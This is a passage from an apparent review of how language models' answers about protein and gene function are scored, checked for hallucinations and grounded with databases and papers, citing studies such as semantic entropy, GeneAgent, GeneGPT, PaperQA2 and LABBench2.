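A score based on shared wording can be higher for a false answer than for a true one. Wu and colleagues give the example of a protein with ABC transporter domains, which help move substances across membranes. One answer named these domains but introduced them in different words from the reference, and scored 0.27 on ROUGE-L. Another copied the reference's opening sentence but named the wrong domains, and scored 0.83.

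They propose a metric called Entity-BLEU, which ignores everything except biological terms from a list of 11,341. In their main tests it uses two quantities. The first, p₁, is the share of the answer's terms that are also in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring terms. With equal weights, the score is

Entity-BLEU = BP × √(p₁ × p₂)

where BP is a penalty for answers with fewer terms than the reference.

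Suppose the reference lists the domains GGDEF, EAL, PAS and MHYT, and a model answers GGDEF, EAL, PAS and ABC transporter. Three of its four terms and two of its three adjacent pairs match the reference, so the score is √(0.75 × 0.67), or 0.71. If the model lists the same terms in the order PAS, EAL, GGDEF, ABC transporter, no pair matches and the score is 0. The order of the domains often doesn't matter to the person asking, so a score based on single terms would be fairer.

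Entity-BLEU exposes answers that only sound right. Given a few sample answers but no related proteins to consult, GPT-4.1 scored 31.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and 0.1 on Entity-BLEU for protein function in the new test. But comparing lists of terms can't catch every error. "Acts on RAB4" and "does not act on RAB4" contain the same biological term but have opposite meanings. Wu and colleagues compared Entity-BLEU with another count of matching terms and with a language model's scores, finding correlations of 0.67 to 0.91, but they did not check it against biologists' judgments.

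A language model can recognize negation when grading answers, but it makes other mistakes. Mungall and Joachimiak first had an AI agent grade the Claude models' answers, but it counted confident descriptions of the wrong kind of protein as abstentions. They replaced it with two separate Claude graders that didn't know which model had written each answer. The two graders agreed on 32 of 36 answers. On the other four, they disagreed about whether a vague answer was an abstention or an error. Both graders were Claude models grading mostly Claude answers, and no human checked their grades.

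The Ministral study relied on a single grader, which Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko hadn't compared with human experts. In two of their 20 published examples, the grader's comment is about a different protein from the one shown. In one of these, the description matches the reference word for word but has a score of 7 and a comment about a protein that binds zinc and copper. The mix-up may affect only the published examples, but if it also affected the full results, some scores belong to the wrong proteins.

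In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used human raters alongside ROUGE-L. Five people scored answers from 0 to 5, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters therefore applied the scale similarly, though raters can agree on a wrong score if none of them knows the protein.

To check an automatic grader, a biologist should score a random sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores. If the two agree on all 60 answers in a sample, their true rate of disagreement could still be about 5 per cent. Reading extra answers from both ends of the scale also helps, because a false detail in a top-scoring description is the error most likely to reach a user, and the grader may give 0 to a correct answer that uses unfamiliar words. The biologist should also mark abstentions separately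 from wrong answers and check that each score belongs to the right protein.

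## Detecting a wrong answer without an answer key

The tests in the last two sections need a reference annotation for every question. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar protein usually has no such reference, but can still look for signs that the answer is wrong. The method that takes the least work is to ask the model to state its confidence. Asking the question several times takes more work and shows whether the answer changes. Methods that split the answer into separate claims and look up each one take the most work.

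*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. Some methods need only the model's text, some need the probabilities of its tokens, and the rest read its internal activity, such as the unknown-entity features described earlier. Users of a commercial chat service often get only the text. The study found that more access to the model raised the best performance a method could reach but didn't guarantee good results. Performance also depended on the model and the kind of task. None of the datasets is about proteins, so a laboratory should test a method on its own questions before relying on it.

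### Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask any chat model for a confidence score along with its answer. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* tested how informative these scores are by giving five models lists of human genes and asking for the process the genes share, a short analysis, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the genes seemed unrelated, the model was supposed to give a score of 0 and write "system of unrelated proteins" instead of naming a process.

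The lists came from the Gene Ontology, where curators have grouped genes under named processes. GPT-4's name agreed with the curators' name for 73 per cent of 1,000 lists. In 60.3 per cent the two names were a close match, and in 13.1 per cent GPT-4 named a broader concept. For example, it answered "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for genes that hold back the breakdown of triglycerides, a type of fat. To count as a close match, GPT-4's name only had to be closer in meaning to the curators' name than to 95 per cent of the 11,943 names in that part of the ontology, so nearly 600 other names could have been closer to GPT-4's.

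To test the confidence scores, the researchers took 100 of the gene lists and made two altered versions of each. One kept half of the original genes and added random ones, and the other was entirely random. GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87 per cent of the random lists and medium or high confidence to 96 per cent of the real ones. It was less confident about the mixed lists than about the real ones. In the paper's illustration, GPT-4 gave 0.92 to a real list, 0.80 to a mixed one and 0 to a random one, while Llama 2 gave 0.87 to all three. The researchers describe the four models other than GPT-4 as falsely confident about random lists.

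These scores are not probabilities. They bunched around a few values, and the researchers counted anything from 0.01 to 0.81 as low confidence, so a score of 0.80 from GPT-4 was a warning, although most readers would take it to mean the answer was probably right.

GPT-4 could often recognise a list of unrelated genes, but these results are much less informative about questions on single proteins. The models were instructed to consider what fraction of the genes take part in the process, so the score partly measures how well the list fits together. That check isn't possible with a single protein, and a false description of one can be coherent. The test with invented bacterial names is a closer parallel because the models rated their knowledge of one name at a time.

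A single score for an answer that contains many claims also doesn't show which of them to doubt. Reviewers checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's analyses of gene groups found in experiments, and could verify every fact in 88 per cent of them. Of the rest, 15 gave a gene the wrong function and 34 contained speculation that the reviewers couldn't verify. In one case, described in the 2024 preprint of *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, GPT-4 named a group of 13 proteins "Endosomal Sorting and Trafficking". It noted that two members, REN and SNRPA1, didn't fit well, and it slightly lowered its score. It also wrote that REN "may be affected by vesicular trafficking processes", for which the reviewers found no evidence.

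Before relying on a model's stated confidence, a laboratory can calibrate it with proteins whose functions are known. If 70 of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right, users should read 0.9 as about 70 per cent. The sample should include little-studied proteins, because a scale based on well-studied ones may not hold for the rest. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between settings, so the laboratory should also repeat the calibration when the model or the type of question changes.

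### Asking the same question several times

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. When asked for the drug's target, a model may answer G12C one time and G12D, a different mutant, another time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they depend on chance in how the model picks its words.

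Their method detects such answers in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with a temperature setting that lets the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model judges. A new answer joins a group if it matches the group's first member, and otherwise starts its own group.
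3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread among different meanings.

The simplest version of the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. Suppose someone asks ten times where a protein sits in the cell, and the model says nucleus six times, mitochondrion three times and endoplasmic reticulum once. The three terms are −0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.31, −0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.36 and −0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.23, which add up to 0.90. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Some other sets of ten answers give these values:

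| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 nucleus | 0 |
| 9 nucleus, 1 mitochondrion | 0.33 |
| 5 nucleus, 5 cytoplasm | 0.69 |
| 6 nucleus, 3 mitochondrion, 1 endoplasmic reticulum | 0.90 |
| 10 different places | 2.30 |

*HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the logarithm of the number of answers, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. The example above then scores 0.90/2.30, or 0.39.

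Farquhar and colleagues' main version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the wording of the answers in each group, after adjusting for length. Simply counting the answers in each group performed about as well, and it works with chat services that don't reveal probabilities.

Unlike earlier methods, this one groups answers by meaning. "It is a nuclear protein" and "The protein sits in the nucleus" state the same fact in different words, so a measure based on wording alone would count them as disagreement.

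Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including BioASQ, which covers the life sciences. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all of which are now old.

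One BioASQ question is about the function of the protein STARD10. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids. Llama 2's first answer was that it inhibits the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth. When the question was repeated, the model's answers linked the protein to cell movement, then to the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and then to fat metabolism in the liver. The method correctly flagged the first answer but couldn't identify the last one as the closest to the truth.

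### What repeated answers miss

If a model calls GMP reductase a glutamate dehydrogenase all ten times, its answers form a single group, so p = 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0 when the model gets the enzyme right all ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training text contained the error.

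This limitation may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer errors that change from one answer to the next than smaller models do, but at least as many consistent errors. All four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on the consistent errors. Different models often made different consistent errors, and adding information from a second model's internal activity improved detection a lot.

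A user without access to a model's internals can ask a model from another company the same question. This won't expose an error that both models learned from the same source, such as a wrong name that software has copied across thousands of TrEMBL entries. Models may also confuse related proteins consistently, because a familiar name or domain could suggest the same wrong function every time, but none of these studies measured that.

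Ten identical answers don't even prove that the model is consistent. A model that gives its usual answer 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of giving it ten times in a row.

In biology, the grouping step can also separate answers that don't conflict. The nucleolus is a structure inside the nucleus, so "it sits in the nucleolus" implies "it sits in the nucleus". The reverse isn't true, so the strict rule puts the two answers in separate groups. If two of the six nucleus answers in the example had been "nucleolus", the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28, even though those two answers wouldn't contradict the other four. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar false alarm in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

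For longer texts they used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "nucleus" with "nucleolus", but the result can depend on the order of the answers. "Nucleus" is compatible with both "nucleolus" and "nuclear envelope", the membrane around the nucleus, although those two places are different. If "nucleus" comes first, all three answers could end up in one group, but if "nucleolus" comes first, "nuclear envelope" starts a second group.

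It is better to decide in advance how much detail matters. A reader who needs only the main compartment can ask the model to choose from a fixed list, which makes the answers trivial to group, but one who needs to distinguish the nucleolus from the rest of the nucleus should keep the strict rule.

Correct answers can vary too. If a protein moves between the nucleus and the cytoplasm, a model might name the nucleus in five answers and the cytoplasm in five others, giving an entropy of 0.69 even though every answer is correct. Asking for every known location avoids some of these false alarms. Open questions such as "what does it do?" are harder to fix, since one answer may describe an enzyme's reaction and another its role in the body.

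Abstentions also need separate treatment. Ten replies of "I don't know" form one group and score 0, the same as ten confident answers that agree. In their work with GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

### Longer answers and newer versions

A paragraph about a protein makes several claims, and two paragraphs may differ only because they cover different topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a text into claims and, for each claim, had a model write six questions that the claim would answer. They collected three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged the results across the six questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, 45 of which were false,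 this method detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It needs 18 new answers per claim, or 180 for a description with ten claims, in addition to writing the questions and comparing the answers.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses an approach that needs less compute. It collects 25 answers to the original prompt and has a small model judge whether each one supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy across these three groups. Checking the groups as well as the score would reveal a claim that all 25 answers contradict, which would score 0, the same as a claim they all support.

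Training a model to follow instructions can make it give nearly the same answer each time even when it is uncertain, which makes the entropy too low. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes further training to make the answers more diverse. The version of the entropy measure that uses probabilities has another problem, because those probabilities can shift a lot after small changes to the model. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adjusts the warning to account for this. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler check for words in an answer that are rare across the other samples, which could help locate an odd detail within a description.

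*BEACON* (2026) uses semantic entropy as one of 31 signals, which also include whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best AUROC was 0.82, while semantic entropy alone got 0.60 on the same test. Semantic entropy got 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' study, so neither of its scores can be assumed to hold for questions about proteins.

### Checking each claim against databases

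Database checks can catch an error that the model repeats every time. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, built such a check around GPT-4. Like the confidence study, their system names the shared function of a list of genes. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a name for the process and a short analysis, using the prompt from the confidence study.
2. GeneAgent turns the name into claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a particular kind of signalling.
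3. It extracts the gene symbols from each claim, uses them to query databases, and compares the claim with the functions it finds. It then labels the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
4. It keeps or revises the name and the analysis in the light of these results.
5. It splits the analysis into claims about individual genes, checks them in the same way, checks the name again and writes the final version.

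The system can consult 18 databases, including the Gene Ontology, pathway collections, NCBI Gene and PubMed. When testing it, Wang and colleagues blocked any database that would have supplied the curators' name for the list.

The 1,106 test lists produced 15,903 claims. GeneAgent couldn't check 0.4 per cent of them because they contained no gene name to search for. Of the rest, it labelled 84 per cent as supported, 1 per cent as partially supported and 8 per cent as refuted, and reached no explicit decision on 7 per cent. The claims without full support came from 794 lists, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of these.

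To find out how reliable GeneAgent's labels are, people reviewed 132 claims from ten lists of proteins studied in cancer. They judged 122 of the labels (92 per cent) to be correct. Because they compared each label with the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, the 92 per cent measures how well the system interpreted that evidence. A label could count as correct even if the database was wrong or incomplete. The sample was also unusual, since GeneAgent had refuted 21 per cent of these claims, compared with 8 per cent overall.

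Wang and colleagues describe two causes of error in GeneAgent. It sometimes rejected an accurate name because the databases didn't cover it, and sometimes accepted a wrong one because it had consulted an unsuitable database. Gaps in coverage could also lead to the rejection of a true claim, such as the one about BLVRB's second function before curators added it to UniProt.

The checks improved the final names only slightly. When all candidate names were ranked by how close they were in meaning to the curators' names, 76.9 per cent of GeneAgent's names were in the top tenth, compared with 74.5 per cent for GPT-4 alone. But GeneAgent produced many more names that were scored as identical in meaning to the curators' names, with 15 compared with 3 for GPT-4 alone.

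Another comparison looks more impressive but is partly circular. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 list the functions of 56 groups of genes and counted a term as correct if it exactly matched one found by g:Profiler, a program that finds functions unusually common in a group. With GeneAgent's reports, 80.7 per cent of GPT-4's terms matched, compared with 56.0 per cent when it had only the gene names. But GeneAgent also uses g:Profiler, and the researchers blocked that program only for lists from the Gene Ontology. These 56 groups came from elsewhere, so the reports may well have contained some of the terms that counted as correct.

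Two experts also compared GeneAgent with GPT-4 on seven lists of mouse genes from melanoma cells. They found GeneAgent's answers more relevant and more comprehensive overall. Neither system did well on one list. GeneAgent answered "cytosolic ribosome", which left out the genes for the ribosomes inside mitochondria.

The same procedure should work for single proteins. A search for GMP reductase would return its real reaction and expose the claim that it acts on glutamate, even if the model repeated that claim every time. But the search must be for the right protein. If someone asks about the phosphatase TRAP and the model describes the malaria protein of the same name, a search for the malaria protein could support every claim. The user should therefore supply the accession. SeqStudio, described earlier as a judge of other models' answers, avoids confusion over shared names because it starts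 from the protein's sequence.

When no suitable database exists, a system can search the web. In *DAHL*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to split answers to biomedical questions into single facts, and a model with web access to label each fact true or false. To check the splitting, they compared the number of facts with a human's count for 99 answers and found no significant difference. However, similar counts don't show that the two lists contained the same facts, and the second model can't check a fact that GPT-4o left out.

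### Checking whether two terms belong together

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, such as (GMP reductase, converts, GMP). Checking a claim against the graph means looking for both things and the right link between them. In *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler check on the kind of pairs that make up such graphs. They had ChatGPT produce about 13,000 pairs, each linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene.

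First they looked up the terms in ontologies (controlled vocabularies such as the Gene Ontology). They found 91 per cent of the drug names and 80 per cent of the gene names, but only 61 per cent of the symptoms. Many of the missing symptoms were real but phrased in everyday language, such as "sad mood" for depression. ChatGPT's identifiers for the terms were often invalid, even when the terms were correct.

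Each pair of terms counted as verified if both appeared in at least one PubMed abstract. Abstracts from 2020 to 2024 contained 90 per cent of the disease–drug pairs, 89 per cent of the disease–gene pairs and 62 per cent of the disease–symptom pairs.

These figures don't measure accuracy, because Hamed and colleagues did not examine how the abstracts relate the two terms in each pair. An abstract reporting that a drug failed to treat a disease would count as support. The paper's sample records list breast cancer, asthma and high cholesterol with carbamazepine, zidovudine and fluoxetine. Doctors use these drugs mainly for epilepsy, HIV and depression, and none is a standard treatment for any of the listed diseases, yet such a pair would pass if one abstract mentioned both terms.

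Proteins would raise the same problem. GMP reductase and IMP dehydrogenase probably appear together in many abstracts, but that doesn't mean they catalyse the same reaction. A search for shared mentions is most useful for finding pairs that never occur together, which deserve a closer look. Hamed and colleagues rightly treat those pairs as not yet verified rather than false.

### A check that found no hallucinations

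*Gene Set Summarization using Large Language Models* seems to contradict much of this evidence. As described earlier, it found no true hallucinations among the terms from GPT-3.5 that the annotations didn't support. That result depends heavily on the paper's definition of a hallucination and on the task it gave the model.

A term passed if it fitted any one gene in a group, which made the rule especially lenient for large groups, which had up to 200 genes. Suppose a random term has a 2 per cent chance of fitting any particular gene, independently of the others. It would fit at least one gene in a group of 50 about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and at least one in a group of 200 about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single protein. A model could score well under this rule without knowing much about any one gene.

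For a group of genes involved in breaking down sugar, GPT-3.5 listed a term for the transport of glucose across membranes. No gene in the group had that annotation. The closest was SLC37A4, which transports glucose-6-phosphate, a chemical relative of glucose. The researchers accepted the term as an alternative way of classifying the gene, but "glucose" would be the wrong answer to a question about what SLC37A4 carries.

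The task was also easy. In two of the three set-ups the prompt included descriptions of the genes, so the model mainly had to summarise text. The researchers didn't ask for database identifiers because they knew that models tend to invent them. They checked for hallucinations only in the lists of terms, not in the accompanying paragraphs, where they noticed the fabricated p-values. All the genes were human, and the researchers report that performance varies for less well-known genes.

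Repeated sampling would have given a very different impression of the same model. A trivial change to the symbols marking the end of the prompt produced lists of terms that had little in common with the old ones. Because a large group of genes has many valid descriptions, the lists could differ without any of them being false. They also often left out the most informative term, which a search for false statements can't detect.

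Wang and colleagues instead treated similar terms as possible hallucinations if they didn't match g:Profiler's results. By that measure, 44 per cent of GPT-4's terms would be suspect when it had only the gene names. But a correct term may not match because it applies to several genes without being unusually common in the group, or because it expresses the right idea in different words. Neither the 44 per cent nor the zero is a good estimate of how often a model invents a function for a single protein.

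### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra work | Needs a database? | Errors it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One number per answer | No | Answers the model itself rates as doubtful | Misses confident errors |
| Repeated sampling | About ten answers per question, plus comparisons | No | Answers that change from one try to the next | Misses errors that stay the same |
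| Repeated sampling for each claim | About 18 answers per claim, plus comparisons | No | Unstable details in a long answer | Misses details that are always wrong |
| Search for shared mentions | One search per pair of terms | Yes, of abstracts | Pairs that never appear together | Accepts the wrong link between two terms |
| Database check of each claim | Several model calls and about 1.2 database queries per claim | Yes | Claims that conflict with the records, even if the model repeats them | Can reject true claims that the records lack |

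A hypothetical example shows why a laboratory may want to combine repeated sampling with another check. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 1,000 proteins and gets 200 wrong. When asked again, it changes 120 of the wrong answers and repeats the other 80. Repeated sampling flags 90 per cent of the wrong answers that change, none of those that stay the same, and 10 per cent of the right answers. In total, it flags 108 wrong answers and 80 right ones.

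Of the 812 answers that remain, 92 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 20 to 11 per cent. But 80 of them are consistent errors, which more sampling won't find. Checking the 812 answers against UniProt would catch those that conflict with a well-supported entry. Where the entry is blank, the laboratory has to search for papers or treat the answer as unconfirmed.

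## Giving the model databases, sequence-analysis tools and papers

Grounding gives a model evidence before it writes its answer, whereas the checks in the previous section begin afterwards. The model can still choose the wrong record, misread the right one or add something from memory.

### One grounded answer, step by step

Suppose someone who works with rats asks a model with access to UniProt, "Where in the cell is TRAP?", meaning the phosphatase. A grounded answer takes four steps:

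1. Resolve the name to an accession. The model searches UniProt and picks the entry for the rat protein, P29288.
2. Fetch the entry. Software sends the accession to UniProt and passes the record to the model.
3. Read the field and its evidence code. The model finds the location field and the tag that shows what the statement rests on.
4. Answer only from that field. The model reports the location, the accession and the kind of evidence.

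The first step fails if the model picks the wrong TRAP, such as the malaria parasite's surface protein. The gene symbol ACP5 is clearer but doesn't specify the species, and a search may well list the human entry first. The model would then describe the human protein in an answer that looked no different. Users can spot this mistake if the reply has to include the accession and species. When a symbol fits two proteins equally well, the model should ask which one the user means.

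The second step can fail because the database doesn't respond or has retired the accession. Software may also truncate a long record, and a missing field then looks the same as a blank one. The model should report the failure, but it may answer from memory instead. A reader who knows the model is connected to UniProt will probably assume the answer came from there.

In the third step, the model may find the right field but miss a condition attached to it. Some statements apply only to one isoform, which is one of several versions of the protein made from the same gene. Some GO terms carry the qualifier NOT, which means that the term does not apply to the protein. The evidence code ECO:0000250 means that a curator carried the statement over from a similar protein, so an answer that presents it as an experimental result overstates the evidence.

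The fourth step is most likely to go wrong when the field is empty, as the location field often is. The correct reply is then that UniProt gives no location. But if "acid phosphatase" appears elsewhere in the record, the model might write "lysosome", because some acid phosphatases work there. Even if the guess is right, the record doesn't support it, and the accession printed next to it wrongly suggests that it does.

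Small failure rates add up over four steps. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). At 99 per cent per step, all four succeed 96 per cent of the time.

A tester can check the fourth step separately by editing the record before the model receives it. If the tester changes "nucleus" to "mitochondrion", an answer based on the record should change too. If the tester deletes the location field, the model should abstain. Any specific location it gives must have come from memory or a guess based on the rest of the record. For everyday use, the model can copy the sentence it relied on, and a simple program can check that the sentence appears in the record. This catches invented quotations but not quotations from the wrong protein's entry.

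### GeneGPT and current database connections

*GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around Codex, an OpenAI model trained partly on program code. The prompt contained a few worked examples showing questions, the web addresses that query NCBI's databases, and the results. When Codex wrote a web address followed by an arrow, the software paused the model, sent the query, pasted the result into the text and let the model continue. Most lookups took two queries, one to find the identifiers that match a name and another to fetch the record.

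GeneGPT scored an average of 0.83 on nine tasks from an early version of GeneTuring, with 50 questions per task. ChatGPT without tools scored 0.12, and the new Bing, a chat service that could search the web, scored 0.44. The comparison was slightly unfair to GeneGPT because an automatic scorer accepted only exact matches for most of its answers, while people scored the other systems and might have accepted near matches.

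GeneGPT's advantage over Bing depended on the type of question. Bing scored close to zero on locating SNPs and aligning DNA, because web pages rarely contain that information. But on two tasks about what genes do, which many web pages describe, Bing averaged 0.91 and GeneGPT 0.84. Shang and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they gave models web access.

Jin and colleagues read all of GeneGPT's errors and sorted most of them into four types:

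- The model queried the wrong database, or none.
- It chose the right service but sent the wrong input, such as a name where an identifier belonged.
- The record contained the answer, but the model failed to extract it.
- The query was right, but the record didn't contain the answer.

Failures to extract the answer were most common for questions about gene function, perhaps because records usually describe a function in a passage of text but list a chromosome as a single value. Most failures on simple questions about aliases and locations occurred because the record lacked the answer.

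GeneGPT did worse on questions where one lookup depended on another. For example, to give the function of the gene associated with a particular SNP, it first had to find the gene. It averaged 0.50 on a set of 150 such questions, compared with 0.24 for Bing.

Users no longer have to build such a system themselves. Anthropic lists read-only connectors that let its research product, Claude Science, query UniProt, GO, the genome database Ensembl and the pathway database Reactome. According to Anthropic's *Connectors and skills*, its PubMed connector also works in other Claude products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a plugin that gives access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, and works with both the company's general models and its specialised one. R&D World reported that plugins for UniProt and PubMed were available in Codex, OpenAI's coding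 agent.

These announcements show which databases a model can reach, but not how often it answers correctly. A model with a connector may still answer from memory instead of using it. Anyone relying on a connector should therefore check the record of the model's queries to confirm that it fetched the right accession.

### Cited articles about human genes

A database entry summarises what curators have read, so answering a question about a recent or detailed finding may require the papers themselves. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested PaperQA2, a system that answers questions from papers. It searches for relevant papers and splits them into passages. A language model then summarises what each promising passage says about the question and scores its relevance. The system writes its answer from the best summaries,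 with citations, and can search again if the evidence seems insufficient.

PaperQA2 correctly answered 66 per cent of 248 multiple-choice questions that each required a particular paper, while human experts with full internet access got 68 per cent. The questions offered "insufficient information" as an option, and PaperQA2 chose it for roughly a fifth of them. Of the questions it did answer, it got 85 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for the experts.

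The same group used PaperQA2 to build WikiCrow, which writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes, covering matters such as the protein's structure, function and interactions. They took 240 genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia article, and drew statements from both versions. Experts who didn't know where a statement came from checked whether its citation supported it:

| Statements | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
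|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0 per cent | 61.5 per cent |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5 per cent | 24.9 per cent |
| No citation | 3.5 per cent | 13.6 per cent |

The researchers also sorted the unsupported statements by cause. In a reasoning error, the statement contradicts its source or goes beyond it. In an attribution error, the article cites the wrong source for a statement that another of its sources probably supports. WikiCrow made fewer than half as many reasoning errors as Wikipedia, but the difference in attribution errors was not statistically significant.

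Wikipedia is a low standard, and an error rate of 13.5 per cent is high for someone who plans to reuse the text. An article with 50 statements would contain about seven whose citations don't support them. However, a reader can find these errors by opening the cited paper.

The test measured whether statements matched their sources, not whether they were true. The choice of genes also made the task easier for both sides, because a gene with a full Wikipedia article has usually been the subject of many papers. For an obscure gene, a system like this has fewer papers to find and may be more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from a paper about a related gene.

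### LABBench2

*LABBench2* tests whether models can find facts in papers and in databases. It contains about 1,900 biology tasks, most with free-text answers. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built it to replace an older benchmark on which models had begun to match or beat human experts in some categories. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version, depending on the model and the type of task.

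The database part, DbQA2, has 86 questions. Laurent and colleagues chose 43 sources by having a language model analyse where researchers got or deposited the data for 1,000 recent biology preprints, then adding suggestions from experts. Specialists wrote questions about obscure details in each source, so that a model would have to look up the answers instead of remembering them. The literature part, LitQA3, has 168 questions, each requiring a model to find a particular paper and read its full text.

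Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard gives the best average score on each part. Edison Scientific, the company behind the benchmark, last updated it in March 2026. These are the results for five kinds of source:

| Source of the answer | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial records | 120 | 93.3 per cent | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Patents | 121 | 90.9 per cent | GPT-5.2 Pro |
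| Research papers (LitQA3) | 168 | 85.1 per cent | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Biological databases (DbQA2) | 86 | 45.3 per cent | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Papers' supplementary files | 125 | 36.8 per cent | GPT-5.2 Pro |

The models found facts in running text much more reliably than in databases or supplementary files. Laurent and colleagues say databases are difficult because they use specialised layouts and identifiers and contain many entries with similar names. The first three steps of the TRAP example present the same obstacles.

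Without tools, the models could hardly answer the database questions. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reported a rerun in which GPT-5.2 without tools got 5.8 per cent right, compared with 7.0 per cent in the original test, a difference of one question. With tools, the same model got 79.9 per cent on the literature questions, close to the original 81.5 per cent. The rerun left out nine literature questions that the grading model refused to score. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the result to about 76 per cent.

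The models also scored higher on average over the whole benchmark with tools. GPT-5.2 went from 34.5 to 60.9 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 34.9 to 51.9 per cent. But the runs with tools also used a high reasoning setting, which may explain part of the gains.

A later study, the DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), shows how much the surrounding software matters. Bioinfoysis splits a task among several agents that plan, search databases, run code and write the answer. On DbQA2 it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 7.8 to 37.2 per cent and that of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from zero to 20.9. The average over four models rose from 3.1 to 27.6 per cent. (The report's summary gives 31.25 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.)

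The best of these scores is below Gemini's 45.3 per cent, but 86 questions are too few to show which system is better. Gemini's true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 35 to 56 per cent, and the true accuracy of GPT-5.5 with Bioinfoysis could be anywhere from about 28 to 48 per cent. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, so current models may do considerably better.

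Not all of the remaining failures were hallucinations. Some runs timed out or crashed before producing an answer. In others, Bioinfoysis couldn't reach the database and abstained, as its rules required. In the rest, it retrieved the data but used the wrong record or field, or miscalculated. Only this last group gave the user false answers, so an accuracy of 37 per cent doesn't mean that 63 per cent of the answers were false.

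Supplying papers doesn't make up for a missing database. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a system that retrieves life-science literature for other models. On the database questions of the original benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 and 1.3 points lower with the retrieved papers than without. The two conditions used slightly different sets of questions, so the small drops may mean nothing, but there was no sign of a benefit. *SciHorizon-GENE* likewise found that PubMed abstracts didn't help models name a gene's GO terms.

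DbQA2's questions are deliberately obscure, so its scores probably underestimate how well a model with database access would answer common questions about proteins. For example, finding a named protein's function in UniProt takes one search and reading one record. The scores are a better guide to performance on questions that combine several databases or depend on a particular database release.

### SeqStudio: evidence from the sequence

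A protein with no name and no useful database entry leaves only its sequence to work from. SeqStudio, the system that Liu and colleagues also used as a judge, runs five programs on the sequence and gives their results to a language model:

- BLAST finds known proteins with similar sequences.
- InterProScan looks for domain signatures.
- UniRule applies UniProt's own annotation rules.
- Foldseek finds proteins with a similar three-dimensional shape.
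- TMHMM predicts which stretches of the chain cross a membrane.

The model weighs these results and fills in six fields: protein family, function, enzyme information, structural class, pathways and location. It adds a confidence score to each and links its claims to the tool outputs. For the rat phosphatase in the example above, BLAST mostly returned annotations about immunity and inflammation, while InterProScan found the signature of an acid phosphatase. SeqStudio identified the enzyme from this signature and kept the other results as background.

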